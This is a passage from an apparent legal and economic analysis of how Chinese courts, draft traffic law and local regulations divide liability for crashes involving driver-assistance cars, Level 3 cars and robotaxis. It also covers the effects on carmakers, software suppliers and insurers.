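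Neither the clause nor the advertising rule clearly covers independent video makers. 经济日报's *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* (2026) blames some of them for spreading clips of people driving without hands on the wheel or eyes on the road. A carmaker that pays for such a clip should be liable for it, but one that merely benefits from it has a good defence.

### When advertising leads to a crash

Slogans for Level 2 cars have mentioned dealing with email on the way to work, according to *智驾警钟再被敲响* (2025). Suppose an owner who has seen that slogan answers an email while driving, and the car hits a pedestrian. The owner may have a claim over the price of the car. The Opinions do not say whether the slogan also increases what the carmaker owes for the accident.

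The carmaker would argue that the two matters are separate, because the advertising rule protects consumers as buyers, and that a driver who trusts an advertisement over the warnings in the car is careless. A criminal court in Suzhou took a similar view of a driver's trust in the system. In March 2025 a car using navigation assistance killed a man setting out a warning triangle behind his broken-down vehicle. The driver, Liang, admitted that he habitually relied on the system and had long confused assistance with automated driving. 第一财经 reports that the court found his misplaced trust had led him to neglect his duty of care and gave him an eleven-month suspended sentence.

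But the court was judging Liang's guilt, so it did not have to decide whether anyone had encouraged his confusion. A civil court dividing the loss could reasonably consider that question. Under Article 3 of the Opinions, the transparency of information about a system and how far the user could foresee the harm are both relevant to fault. The Huaihua case suggests that advertising may also help to establish the defect.

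If the car had no defect, the pedestrian could try to use the general fault rule to sue the carmaker for encouraging drivers to look away. The vehicle article's rule on joint suits would not apply, because it requires a defect. Article 1172 of the Civil Code could still apply, since it covers wrongdoers of any kind.

It would be difficult to prove that the advertising influenced the driver. A system's name affects what people think is safe. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with no more than a third for other makers' names. But this does not show why a particular driver looked away. The owner may never have seen the slogan, or may have heard many warnings from the car since. Drivers also have an incentive to blame an advertisement after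 a crash.

The Florida verdict against Tesla shows that such an argument can succeed. Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) traces the case to consumers' belief that the car can drive without them. A federal judge later refused to overturn the award, according to S&P Global's *US federal judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla*. The jury did not specify how much of Tesla's share was due to its marketing.

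Under Chinese law, advertising should probably affect how the loss is divided if it promised the ability that failed and the driver relied on it. A company that advertised reliable braking for stationary vehicles should pay more if a driver trusted that claim and hit one. A vague slogan about the future of driving should make little difference. In either case, the driver would usually still bear a large share of the loss, because the law and the car's warnings both require the driver to stay attentive.

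If courts ignore advertising when they divide liability, a driver could win triple damages on the price of the car because of a misleading slogan, without any increase in what the carmaker owes an injured pedestrian. The pedestrian could collect from those damages only as one of the driver's creditors.

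## Cars with no human driver

In the Opinions' article on vehicles, the rule on joint suits covers only driver assistance. The Opinions therefore do not specify how to divide a loss between the maker of a Level 3 car and a person who ignored a takeover request, or whose conduct a court should judge when a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel.

### Why the rule stops at driver assistance

Zhang Li explained to 安 that an automated car has no driver whose fault could be shared. This reasoning fits a robotaxi, whose passenger sits in the back and has no duties. It fits a Level 3 car less well, because someone sits at the wheel and must take over when the system asks. If that person ignores the request and the car hits somebody, it matters little to the victim whether the failure is classed as one of driving or supervision.

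The duty to supervise that Zhang suggests for occupants would also need to be defined. It would presumably include staying awake, staying in the driver's seat and responding to requests to take over. It cannot include watching the road, since a Level 3 system exists to relieve people of that.

The gap in the Opinions is smaller than it looks, because a court could divide a loss between a Level 3 driver and a carmaker under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, which covers wrongdoers of any kind. The Opinions cannot narrow a statute, even if the Supreme People's Court left automated cars out on purpose, as a carmaker might argue.

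Zheng Zhifeng, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, has a more basic objection. Zheng told China Youth Daily that the traffic law's rules for traditional vehicles cannot apply directly to automated cars, because those rules are based on a driver's conduct and fault. According to the official commentary, however, the rules do apply until a statute replaces them.

Compulsory insurance pays whether or not a human was driving, and a pedestrian's basic claim against the car's side does not depend on who, if anyone, was in the driver's seat. But Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law sharply reduces what the car's side owes when it is not at fault, and the law does not specify when a car without a driver is at fault.

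Guiding Case 271 doesn't settle who is liable at Level 3 either, because it concerned a Level 2 car and the court had no reason to decide the question. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) summarised the case more broadly, as keeping primary responsibility with human drivers until full autonomy arrives. Read literally, that would include a Level 3 driver whose system was working normally.

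### How many automated cars are on the road

Among cars that people can buy, Zhang was right that hardly any automated ones were on the road outside tests and demonstration projects. *自动驾驶首次被写入法律* (武, 2026) reports that the industry ministry issued the first two Level 3 permits on 15 December 2025. One model was for congested city roads and the other for expressways, and both could operate only in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing. The Changan in Chongqing could drive itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour, and the Arcfox in Beijing at up to 80. Ride-hailing companies, not private owners, were to run them.

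Robotaxis are more common. Pony.ai had 1,159 at the end of 2025, and WeRide passed 1,000 soon afterwards, counting its foreign fleets. Baidu's Apollo Go provided 3.1 million rides with no human driver in the third quarter of 2025, most of them in Chinese cities. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reported 57,000 kilometres of road open to testing and 220 million kilometres driven.

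China has more than 350 million cars, so even 5,000 robotaxis would be about one car in 70,000. Zhang's remark is therefore a fair description of the country as a whole, but a less convincing reason for having no rule, because robotaxis work long hours in a few cities and carry millions of passengers. Pedestrians there can be hit by a "demonstration" vehicle as easily as by any other.

### The draft traffic law

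The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has 170 articles in nine chapters, 法治日报 reports. Chapter 6 (Articles 95 to 103) covers automated vehicles. After the first reading in August 2026, the public could comment until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). In *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), NPC Observer expected the draft to pass after three readings. The draft seems not to have had a second reading by early December, and it leaves its effective date blank.

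Under draft Article 97, if an automated car breaks a traffic rule while its automated driving function is active, the manufacturer or importer must answer to the police for the violation unless it proves that the violation was unrelated to the function. The company might be able to prove this if a passenger had refused to wear a seat belt, for example, but not if the car had run a red light. When the function is off, or the car has only driver assistance, the ordinary rules apply and the driver is responsible.

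Caijing's *自动驾驶出事，找谁赔？* (2026) notes that the public security ministry's 2021 proposal made the driver and the developer of the driving system responsible, according to law, for both violations and accidents. The legislature did not adopt it. The 2026 draft replaces the developer with the manufacturer and covers only violations.

The change in which company is responsible matters for robotaxi companies such as Pony.ai, whose driving system runs in cars built by Toyota, GAC and BAIC. On a literal reading of Article 97, if Pony.ai's software makes one of these cars turn illegally, the carmaker is responsible and Pony.ai is not, unless the authorities also treat Pony.ai as a manufacturer.

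The fine would be small. Draft Article 130 fines drivers, owners and managers 50 to 200 yuan for ordinary violations, or up to 500 yuan in serious cases. The draft has no separate scale for manufacturers. If the same scale applied to them, a carmaker would pay 2 million yuan for 10,000 violations at 200 yuan each, which is unlikely to change how it writes software. Licence points worry human drivers more than fines do, but they don't affect a company.

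Under the stronger measures in draft Article 101, the authorities can order a company to suspend an automated driving system that poses a safety risk, stop using it altogether or recall the cars. Zhang told 第一财经 that making companies answer for violations is meant more to push them to improve their products than to punish them. That is plausible if the police use the violations as evidence of a fault across the fleet. A pattern of illegal turns could then lead to a suspension that costs the company far more than the fines.

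### What the draft leaves out about compensation

Article 97 of the draft covers traffic violations, and fines for those go to the state, not to the injured, so the text does not make carmakers pay for accidents. Some commentators read it more broadly. The AI specialist Guo Tao told Beijing Business Today that responsibility for violations and accidents had lacked a basis in national law, and that the revision makes the carmaker the responsible party while automated driving is active.

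Draft Article 91 keeps the compensation scheme of the present Article 76, including the 10% limit on liability when the car's side is not at fault. Draft Article 93 adds that producers and sellers of defective vehicles or parts must pay compensation "according to law" if the defect causes an accident or makes the damage worse. This relies on product liability law and creates no special rule for automated cars. The mention of parts could help a victim sue a supplier, but the article does not settle whether software counts as a part.

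Zheng Fei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told 第一财经 that the draft mainly deals with administrative responsibility and that civil, product and criminal liability need further rules. Zhang defended the omission, arguing that a compensation rule would have to add manufacturers, operators and system developers to the human parties that traffic law already recognises. Zhang doubts that the time is right for this.

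Zhang has a case for waiting, since Level 3 cars have been on public roads for less than a year and a badly chosen rule would be hard to remove. But legislators could address the 10% limit now by providing that an automated car's mistake counts as the fault of the car's side. That would protect pedestrians without deciding how manufacturers, operators and software companies divide the compensation.

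Even without such a rule, a finding under Article 97 could help a victim. A manufacturer that has already been held responsible for a failure to give way will have difficulty arguing in a civil court that the system drove correctly. The finding alone would not prove a defect, because a car could break a rule to avoid something worse.

### Insurance and duties

Draft Article 99 requires compulsory traffic insurance for automated cars and leaves the details to the State Council, China's cabinet. It newly allows the cabinet to set different terms for these cars, so the cabinet could raise the limits or require the manufacturer to buy the policy. Zheng Fei says who should pay is one of the hardest points to settle. Article 99 also encourages, but does not require, manufacturers, owners and managers to buy commercial insurance.

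The person in the driver's seat may need insurance more than before. Zhou Yanfang, an insurance executive and national legislator, points out in National Business Daily that when the system drives, that person becomes a user and can be harmed by its errors. If a Level 3 system steers into a barrier, an injured person in the driver's seat would have to rely on separate insurance for that seat or prove a defect, as an injured Level 2 driver would. Zhou suggests studying whether compulsory insurance should include drivers or whether product liability insurance should cover them.

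Most of the chapter's duties fall on manufacturers. Before approval, their cars must pass a test showing that they obey traffic rules. Manufacturers must prevent the function from switching on outside its design conditions, train owners and managers, supply clear manuals and videos, and give police the data they need. Under Article 98, police investigating a crash can retrieve the car's data, and the company must cooperate.

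The chapter does not mention robotaxi operators as such. An operator would count as the car's owner or manager, a role with almost no special duties. This is surprising because the operator decides where the fleet runs, maintains the sensors and employs the remote staff who help cars that get stuck.

Users' one clear duty is not to alter the automated driving function. Under Article 157, anyone who installs an automated driving system in a registered car, or alters an existing one, without authorisation faces a fine of two to ten times any illegal gains, or 20,000 to 50,000 yuan if the gains are below 10,000 yuan. Zhang wants rules for people who use a car with a bypassed system. Zhang would also require Level 3 cars to monitor their drivers and to slow down or pull over if the driver falls asleep.

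Zheng Fei notes that the draft does not say how much time a driver has to take over or what counts as a proper response, so responsibility is unclear when the danger arises while the system is driving but the crash happens after the human has taken control. Without a statutory standard, courts will have to work one out from manuals, technical standards and ordinary ideas of care.

### Local rules

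Several cities made their own rules before the national legislature acted. Shenzhen's regulation on intelligent connected vehicles took effect on 1 August 2022. If the car's side is responsible for an accident, the driver pays for the harm, even if the system was driving. If the car is fully automated and has no driver, the owner or manager pays. Whoever pays can then recover the money from the producer or seller if a defect caused the accident. The regulation assigns responsibility for traffic violations in the same way.

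Shenzhen's rule gets victims compensated quickly, but it is hard on Level 3 drivers, who have to pay for the system's error first and then sue the car's maker. The rule is also hard to apply to robotaxis, because the regulation defines full automation as the ability to drive wherever a human could, and a robotaxi that works only in a mapped district cannot do that.

The 2023 rules on driverless cars in Shanghai's Pudong district are clearer on this point. The company that the car belongs to compensates the victim first, and can then recover from the system developer, carmaker or equipment supplier responsible. This is probably the most useful of the local models, because the victim needs to identify only one company and the rule names the software developer.

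Beijing's regulation took effect on 1 April 2025 and covers cars at Level 3 and above, including private cars. It deals mainly with how companies move from testing to commercial use, and leaves the division of compensation largely to national law. It differs from the Shenzhen and Pudong rules partly because those two places can depart from some national rules and Beijing cannot. Shenzhen has this power as a special economic zone, and Pudong has it under a separate authorisation. Kong Xiangwen, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Caijing that local experiments had shown the limits of local powers over questions such as liability.

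Under the 2023 notice on the national pilot scheme for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, 武 reports, the pilot operator bears the main responsibility for accidents, and each car needs at least 5 million yuan of liability insurance. The operator applies together with the carmaker and, 段 and colleagues explain, has to monitor the cars in real time and manage the safety staff. The notice is a ministry document that companies accept as a condition of joining, so it does not bind courts in cases outside the scheme.

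If the draft traffic law passes, a Level 3 driver in Shenzhen would no longer be responsible for violations under national law, although the city might try to keep its own rule. The city's rule on compensation could continue because the draft does not replace it.

### A Level 3 driver who does not take over

Suppose a privately owned Level 3 car is driving itself at 70 kilometres an hour when it reaches roadworks that its system can't handle. It signals the person in the driver's seat to take over. Ten seconds later that person is still watching a film, and the car hits a road worker, whose losses come to 1.5 million yuan. The car has 1 million yuan of voluntary third-party insurance.

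Under current law, the compulsory insurer pays up to 200,000 yuan, the voluntary insurer pays 1 million and the driver owes the remaining 300,000. The worker can also sue the carmaker. A Level 3 car that keeps driving at speed after nobody responds to its request to take over is probably defective, since the draft safety standard described in Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) would require it to pull over and stop. The final standard takes effect in July 2027.

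If a court attributes 60% of the harm to the driver and 40% to the car's failure to stop, the carmaker ultimately bears 600,000 yuan. The insurers and the driver, who have paid the worker, can recover that sum from the carmaker and bear the remaining 900,000 yuan between them.

The draft traffic law would not change these amounts. It would make the manufacturer responsible for any traffic violation if the function was still active. The manufacturer could argue that the driver's failure to respond caused the violation, but it would struggle to prove that the violation was unrelated to automated driving, because asking the driver for help is part of the function. If the system had switched itself off after ten seconds, the police might treat the driver as responsible instead.

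The length of the warning could also change the result. With two seconds' notice, the car would be only about 39 metres from the roadworks when the warning came. A driver who reacted at once might have done nothing wrong, and the carmaker should then bear most or all of the final cost.

Private buyers could not yet get a car with no human driver in late 2026. In the pilot scheme, the 5 million yuan of insurance would easily cover the worker's losses, and the operator would pay anything the insurance did not. The operator could then seek repayment from the carmaker or the safety operator if either was at fault.

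### A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody in the front seats hits a pedestrian crossing correctly. The pedestrian's losses come to 2 million yuan. The company that runs the service owns the car and has 5 million yuan of accident cover on top of the compulsory policy.

| Source of payment | Car's side at fault | Car's side blameless |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | 200,000 | 19,900 |
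| Operator and its other insurance | 1,800,000 | About 198,000 |
| Left to claim for a defect | 0 | About 1,782,000 |

An operator could argue for the right-hand column on the grounds that it maintained the car, tested the software and employed careful staff, so nobody on its side was at fault. If a court agreed, a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi would be far worse off than one hit by a human who drove the same way.

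A court should reject that argument. The official commentary's first step treats the car as one party, so the court should compare what the car did with what traffic rules required. A car that fails to give way at a crossing is at fault in that sense even if no person was careless. Police already allocate responsibility for crashes largely according to who broke which rule. But the commentary does not state this explicitly, so a pedestrian's lawyer would be wise to sue for a defect as well.

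Who finally pays depends on what caused the accident. If the brakes were faulty, the operator and its insurer can recover from the carmaker. If a remote employee told the car to proceed, the operator bears the loss as the employer. If the operator wrote the defective driving software itself, it may have nobody to recover from. If another company supplied the software, the operator, like any other claimant, faces uncertainty over whether code is a product.

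Under the draft, the manufacturer would be responsible for the failure to give way, but the operator and its insurers would still pay the pedestrian first. One company could therefore pay the fine while another compensates the victim for the same mistake.

A passenger in the robotaxi would have an easier claim than the pedestrian, because the passenger does not have to show that the operator was careless or the car defective. Under Article 823 of the Civil Code, a carrier must compensate a passenger injured during the journey unless the injury was caused by the passenger's own health, intentional conduct or gross negligence.

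### Accidents so far

In July 2024 an Apollo Go car touched a pedestrian in Wuhan. Baidu said the car had moved off on a green light while the pedestrian was crossing against a red one. The pedestrian went to hospital for checks and had no obvious injuries. Even if the car was partly to blame, compulsory insurance would cover a medical bill of a few thousand yuan, so accidents like this rarely give anyone a reason to sue.

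In August 2025 another Apollo Go car, with a passenger inside, drove into a deep construction pit in Chongqing. Local people used a ladder to help the passenger out, who was apparently unhurt. If the passenger had been injured, the claim against the carrier would have been simple. The harder dispute would have been among the operator, the maker of the system that failed to avoid the pit, and whoever had failed to fence the pit properly.

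In the much more serious accident in Zhuzhou in December 2025, a robotaxi run under the Hello brand dragged a woman beneath it. How much compensation she received, and from whom, does not seem to be public.

The same is true of the other accidents, and it is hard to find published judgments that divide the loss after a robotaxi injures someone. Operators have large insurance policies and good reasons to settle quickly, since a trial would expose their data and keep the accident in the news. Settlement may suit victims too, but it gives courts few chances to develop the rules that Zhang wants to come from practice.

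## Effects on carmakers, suppliers and insurers

Three months after the court published the Opinions, most claims about their effects on the industry are still predictions. No judgment applying the vehicle article is publicly known, although one may exist. Companies made their best-known promises to pay for accidents before the Opinions were published. The number of cars and companies that the vehicle article could affect is easier to estimate.

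### How many cars, whose software and how many crashes

Combined driver assistance (Level 2) was in 16.2% of passenger cars in 2020 and 64.9% in 2025, according to industry ministry figures in 中国证券报's *智能网联汽车产业商业化落地提速* (2026). The 2026 figure had reached 70.5% by late July, according to 唐's *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%* (2026).

Those shares describe new cars, but accidents depend on all the cars on the road. At the end of August, about 61 million cars had combined driver assistance, and about 15 million of those could also follow a navigation route, an official says in 第一财经's *截至今年8月底，国内约6100万辆乘用车搭载组合驾驶辅助功能* (2026). The 61 million are roughly one in six of China's cars. The figure includes every car that has the function, regardless of how much its owner uses it.

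Private counts of how many new cars have Level 2 functions differ. Internet Info Agency (2026) cites the data firm QuestAuto, which found them in 77.3% of new electric and plug-in hybrid cars in December 2025. Gasgoo's *Two Companies Underwrite Risk, Industry Stays Silent* gives 58.2% for the first four months of 2026. Carmakers are very unlikely to have removed the functions from so many cars in so short a time. Gasgoo also lists a more advanced "L2+" group at 29.2%, so the two counts may classify the same cars differently.

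Momenta supplied the software for about 13% of the cars with city navigation assistance sold from January to November 2025. 环球网 (2026) reports that carmakers sold 3.13 million such cars, of which Momenta supplied 414,400. Its reported 61% market share covers only cars with third-party software, which the figures put at about 680,000. One of Huawei's partnership models accounted for another 20% of that third-party market. Most of the cars without Momenta's software presumably ran the carmaker's own, or Huawei's under an arrangement that the count leaves out.

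Some suppliers' products are used by many car brands, so a flaw in a shared part could lead to claims against all of those brands at once. Huawei wants its Qiankun ADS system in more than 80 models by the end of 2026, up from 30 in November 2025, according to AutoTechInsight's *Huawei expands Qiankun ADS to 80 vehicle models, targeting 3 million sales*. The chip company Horizon works with more than 40 carmakers and brands, according to 人民日报海外版's *2026世界智能网联汽车大会在京举行* (2026).

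The accident figures are the least reliable. Gasgoo reports 137 accidents involving driver assistance in the first half of 2025, 43% more than a year earlier, but names no source and does not say whether the system had to be on for an accident to be counted. Official statistics record roughly 250,000 road accidents a year in China, so 137 in six months would be about one in 900. That seems far too low for a function in tens of millions of cars. The figure may include only crashes that reached the news, in which case the rise could partly reflect press interest after the fatal Xiaomi crash in March 2025.

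No official national count of crashes involving driver assistance seems to be public. Without that count and the distance cars travel with the system on, outsiders cannot tell whether driver assistance makes crashes more or less frequent.

### What has happened since September

The lack of known judgments is unsurprising because a Chinese court normally has six months to decide an ordinary first-instance case, and expert examinations can add to that. A victim who sued the day after publication might not get a judgment until spring 2027. Judges at the Beijing Financial Court used simulated cases when they explained their approach in October.

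No company is known to have rewritten its manuals or supply contracts because of the Opinions. This is weak evidence about contracts, because companies keep them confidential. Advertising is public, and at a car launch in November a speaker said people could sleep while driving, which suggests that the Opinions may not have made carmakers more careful about their claims. The statement was quickly corrected, but that may have had nothing to do with the Opinions, because regulators were already policing such claims.

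Executives have not publicly cut back their plans. At an industry conference in Beijing six weeks after the Opinions' publication, Momenta's chief executive, Cao Xudong, predicted that Level 3 and Level 4 would spread quickly in 2027 and 2028, 中国证券报 reports. Zhao Fei, general manager of Changan, expected mass production of Level 3 cars in 2027 and commercial Level 4 services in 2028. These forecasts are limited evidence of the Opinions' effect, because companies attend such events to promote themselves and the rule on joint suits covers only driver assistance. Industry ministry officials were more guarded, saying they would proceed "prudently" with the Level 3 pilot, according to 央视新闻.

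### More records and more lawsuits

The data rule should encourage carmakers to keep better records, since a complete log can show a driver's mistakes and an unexplained gap can count against the company. The incentive is stronger for a company that trusts its software. A company with a weak system might prefer to store as little as the rules allow.

The mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, which applies from January 2027, includes requirements on data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). If new cars keep longer logs or come with clearer instructions in 2027, the standard is a more likely cause than the Opinions. It would be better evidence of the Opinions' influence if a carmaker used a software update to extend the logs on older cars.

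Joint suits could bring carmakers into many ordinary accident cases that they used to avoid. Carmakers can no longer safely plan on the driver always being liable at Level 2. Cao Guangping, a partner at the consultancy Cheshang, told Gasgoo in July that this was the rule, but it was already too simple where compensation was concerned.

A carmaker could also overestimate what it might owe if it relied on an excerpt from China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). In it, the law professor Shen Weixing says the driver, manufacturer and seller will share liability after a driver-assistance accident, but the excerpt omits the condition that the car must have a defect.

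Many of the new cases will probably be small. Suppose a cyclist has 60,000 yuan of losses and a court might order the carmaker to pay 30%, or 18,000 yuan. If lawyers and experts would cost the carmaker 50,000 yuan, it saves money by settling, even when it thinks the software worked properly. But a company that settles every such claim will attract more of them, so it may fight some small cases even when settling would cost less.

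Insurers may become more important than accident victims as claimants against carmakers. A victim usually sues over one accident, while a large motor insurer pays for thousands and can compare them. If 40 claims involve the same model failing to detect stationary lorries, the insurer has the money to investigate and a reason to seek recourse from the carmaker. No insurer is known to have pursued a carmaker over such a group of claims yet.

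### Supply contracts

A carmaker is liable for defects in its car even if another company wrote the faulty code, while the supplier's liability to victims is uncertain. More claims should therefore make carmakers push harder for indemnities, or promises by suppliers to reimburse them. Carmakers will also want contracts that give them quick access to suppliers' logs, because a court could order them to produce data they do not hold.

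Suppliers have good reason to resist unlimited indemnities. Even a supplier that caps its liability at 20 million yuan for each of five carmakers could owe 100 million yuan within a few months if one faulty update causes accidents in all five brands. It would probably charge more for its software, buy insurance, or insist on approving how each carmaker installs the system.

The size of the indemnity will also depend on bargaining power, which favours Momenta or Huawei over a small brand without its own driving software. An April report by Internet Info Agency predicted that carmakers might eventually share the cost of insurance premiums with suppliers, according to each company's technical responsibility. That is plausible, but insurers would first need to know which company's part had failed.

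In July 2026 the supplier Yinwang raised the list price of its advanced driving package from 32,000 to 36,000 yuan and extended its accident cover from one year to three. The increase was probably not a charge for liability. Gasgoo reports that Huawei attributed it to hardware costs, and that spot prices for high-end automotive memory had risen by more than 300%.

### Carmakers' promises to pay

*智驾安全靠谁兜底* (杨, 2026) reports that more than ten brands have offered some protection for accidents involving driver assistance. Their terms vary widely. The table draws on *“智驾险”落地还有多远？* (樊, 2026), *从智驾险到企业直赔* (闫, 2026), and two reports by 薛瑾, *“智驾险”离真保险还有多远* (2025) and *智驾险仍徘徊“兜底服务”阶段* (2025).

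| Company | What it covers | Limit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYD | City navigation, free for one year | None | Driver follows the rules; car is at fault because of driver assistance |
| Yinwang | Parking, lane-centring and navigation, for one or three years | 100,000 yuan for damage to the car | System is on; police find the car at fault; owner's insurance normally pays first |
| XPeng | Parking and navigation, for 239 yuan a year | 1 million yuan | Owner buys motor insurance through XPeng; accident happens within five seconds of the system switching off |

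BYD also covers accidents during automated parking for the life of the car. Its owners do not have to claim on their own policies, so an accident under either promise should not raise their premiums. Yinwang's cover is clearly narrower under the terms that 樊 got from customer service, although Gasgoo describes it as mirroring BYD's. For accidents while driving, the owner must have both compulsory and voluntary insurance and claim on both. Only some parking accidents are exempt from this, and for those the owner must have the car repaired at the brand's own centre.

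The requirement that the system be on could defeat many claims. In the Xiaomi crash, the driver took over one to three seconds before impact. XPeng's extra five seconds would cover a crash like that, but Yinwang's condition, read literally, would exclude it. A driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a collision, as a Level 2 driver should, could then be worse off than one who did nothing.

Under these promises, the owner does not have to prove a defect. But the company still decides whether its own system caused the accident, using data that usually only it holds. Yang (杨) compares this to a player who is also the referee. The data rule may help an owner who sues over a refused payment, because the owner could ask the court to demand the event records. The promises do not cover fines, licence points or criminal penalties, which remain with the driver.

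BYD and Yinwang had announced these offers by late June, before the Opinions were issued, so the Opinions did not cause them. Cao Guangping sees them partly as a defensive response to competition from Tesla's Full Self-Driving. BYD's decision when the first one-year terms end will be better evidence of the Opinions' effect, because the company will by then have some experience of claims under the vehicle article.

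Most companies have not matched BYD. XPeng, NIO and Li Auto charge for their cover, and NIO and Li Auto also cap what they pay and make owners claim on their own insurance first. Gasgoo offers several explanations, and the most convincing is company size. BYD has about 3.15 million cars with driver assistance, so a payment of 3 million yuan costs it about 1 yuan per car. For a company with 100,000 such cars, the same payment costs 30 yuan per car, and two or three bad accidents could use up a year's budget. Many smaller companies also buy their software from others and hesitate to guarantee a system whose limits they do not control.

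### What insurers sell

Ordinary motor policies do not exclude accidents that happen with driver assistance on, as 杨 points out, so owners have more protection than some of the marketing implies. Several leading motor insurers told 薛瑾 in mid-2026 that they had no separate product for consumers, though carmakers could buy some forms of product liability insurance. No such consumer product seems to have reached the market by early December.

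The industry gives three reasons: pricing, data and fault. Zhu Junsheng, an insurance scholar, said driver assistance may make accidents rarer but each one more expensive. For example, if 1,000 cars have 100 accidents a year costing 10,000 yuan each, insurers need 1,000 yuan per car to cover the claims. If driver assistance prevents 20 of those accidents but damaged sensors raise the average cost to 14,000 yuan, insurers need 1,120 yuan per car.

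Software updates make past claims a poor guide to future ones. Guo Jinlong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says that constant changes to the algorithms leave insurers without stable data. For example, a year of data on how often a car model brakes too late may no longer apply once the carmaker replaces the braking software.

The Opinions clarify fault more than they improve insurers' access to data. They confirm that a driver and a carmaker can both be liable, which makes recourse against the carmaker easier to plan. But a court order for event records covers one accident, and an insurer needs records from a whole fleet to set a premium. Kang Leishan, a law professor at China University of Petroleum, wants a system that the data rule does not create, in which carmakers supply the data, independent bodies write the accident reports and insurers pay on the basis of those reports,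 all under regulators' supervision.

If insurers recover more from carmakers, drivers may benefit less than they expect. An insurer that pays a pedestrian 1 million yuan and recovers 300,000 from the carmaker can charge less for motor insurance, but the carmaker will probably raise its car prices to cover some of that 300,000. Safer manufacturers would still benefit, provided that insurers charged different premiums for different models.

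Shen Xiaojun, a law professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, made similar predictions about the carmakers' promises when he spoke to Fan before the Opinions were issued. He expected motor insurers to pay out less, carmakers to buy more product liability insurance and some owners to drop their voluntary third-party cover. Dropping it would be risky because, under most schemes, the carmaker pays nothing if the driver causes an accident with the system off. Some schemes also require owners to have voluntary insurance. Shen accepts that owners could safely drop it only if the promises covered much the same accidents as insurance does.

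Regulators want insurers to develop new products faster. In March 2026, Beijing's financial regulator began a project to develop commercial insurance for intelligent electric cars at every level of automation, and in June, Shenzhen encouraged insurers to study a combined product. Both steps came before the Opinions, so if a new insurance policy appears in 2027, the Opinions may not be the cause.

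### Help or burden?

Some people in the industry want liability to be clearer. Ji Lihui, who runs a Level 3 project at carmaker BAIC, said in 环球网's *从“缺位”到“补位”* that uncertainty over who is responsible had long been the main obstacle to selling intelligent driving. He was welcoming the Beijing insurance project, but his argument also applies to the Opinions. He also expects insurance to push carmakers to improve their technology. An insurance manager at another carmaker told 樊 that companies would gladly pass the risk to insurers if a suitable product existed.

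The average cost to carmakers may be quite small. Suppose that each year one in 10,000 of the 61 million cars with driver assistance leads to a successful claim against its maker, and that the maker's share averages 100,000 yuan. Carmakers would then pay 610 million yuan for 6,100 claims, or 10 yuan per car. The claim rate is only an assumption, but even at ten times that rate, the cost would be 100 yuan per car each year, less than half of what XPeng charges for its cover.

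The burden would be much heavier for a small company whose product has one serious flaw, since the claims against it would arrive together and might exceed its insurance. How much each defendant will have to pay matters more to such a company than the court's confirmation of who can be sued, but neither the company nor its insurer can estimate that amount reliably until courts publish some judgments.
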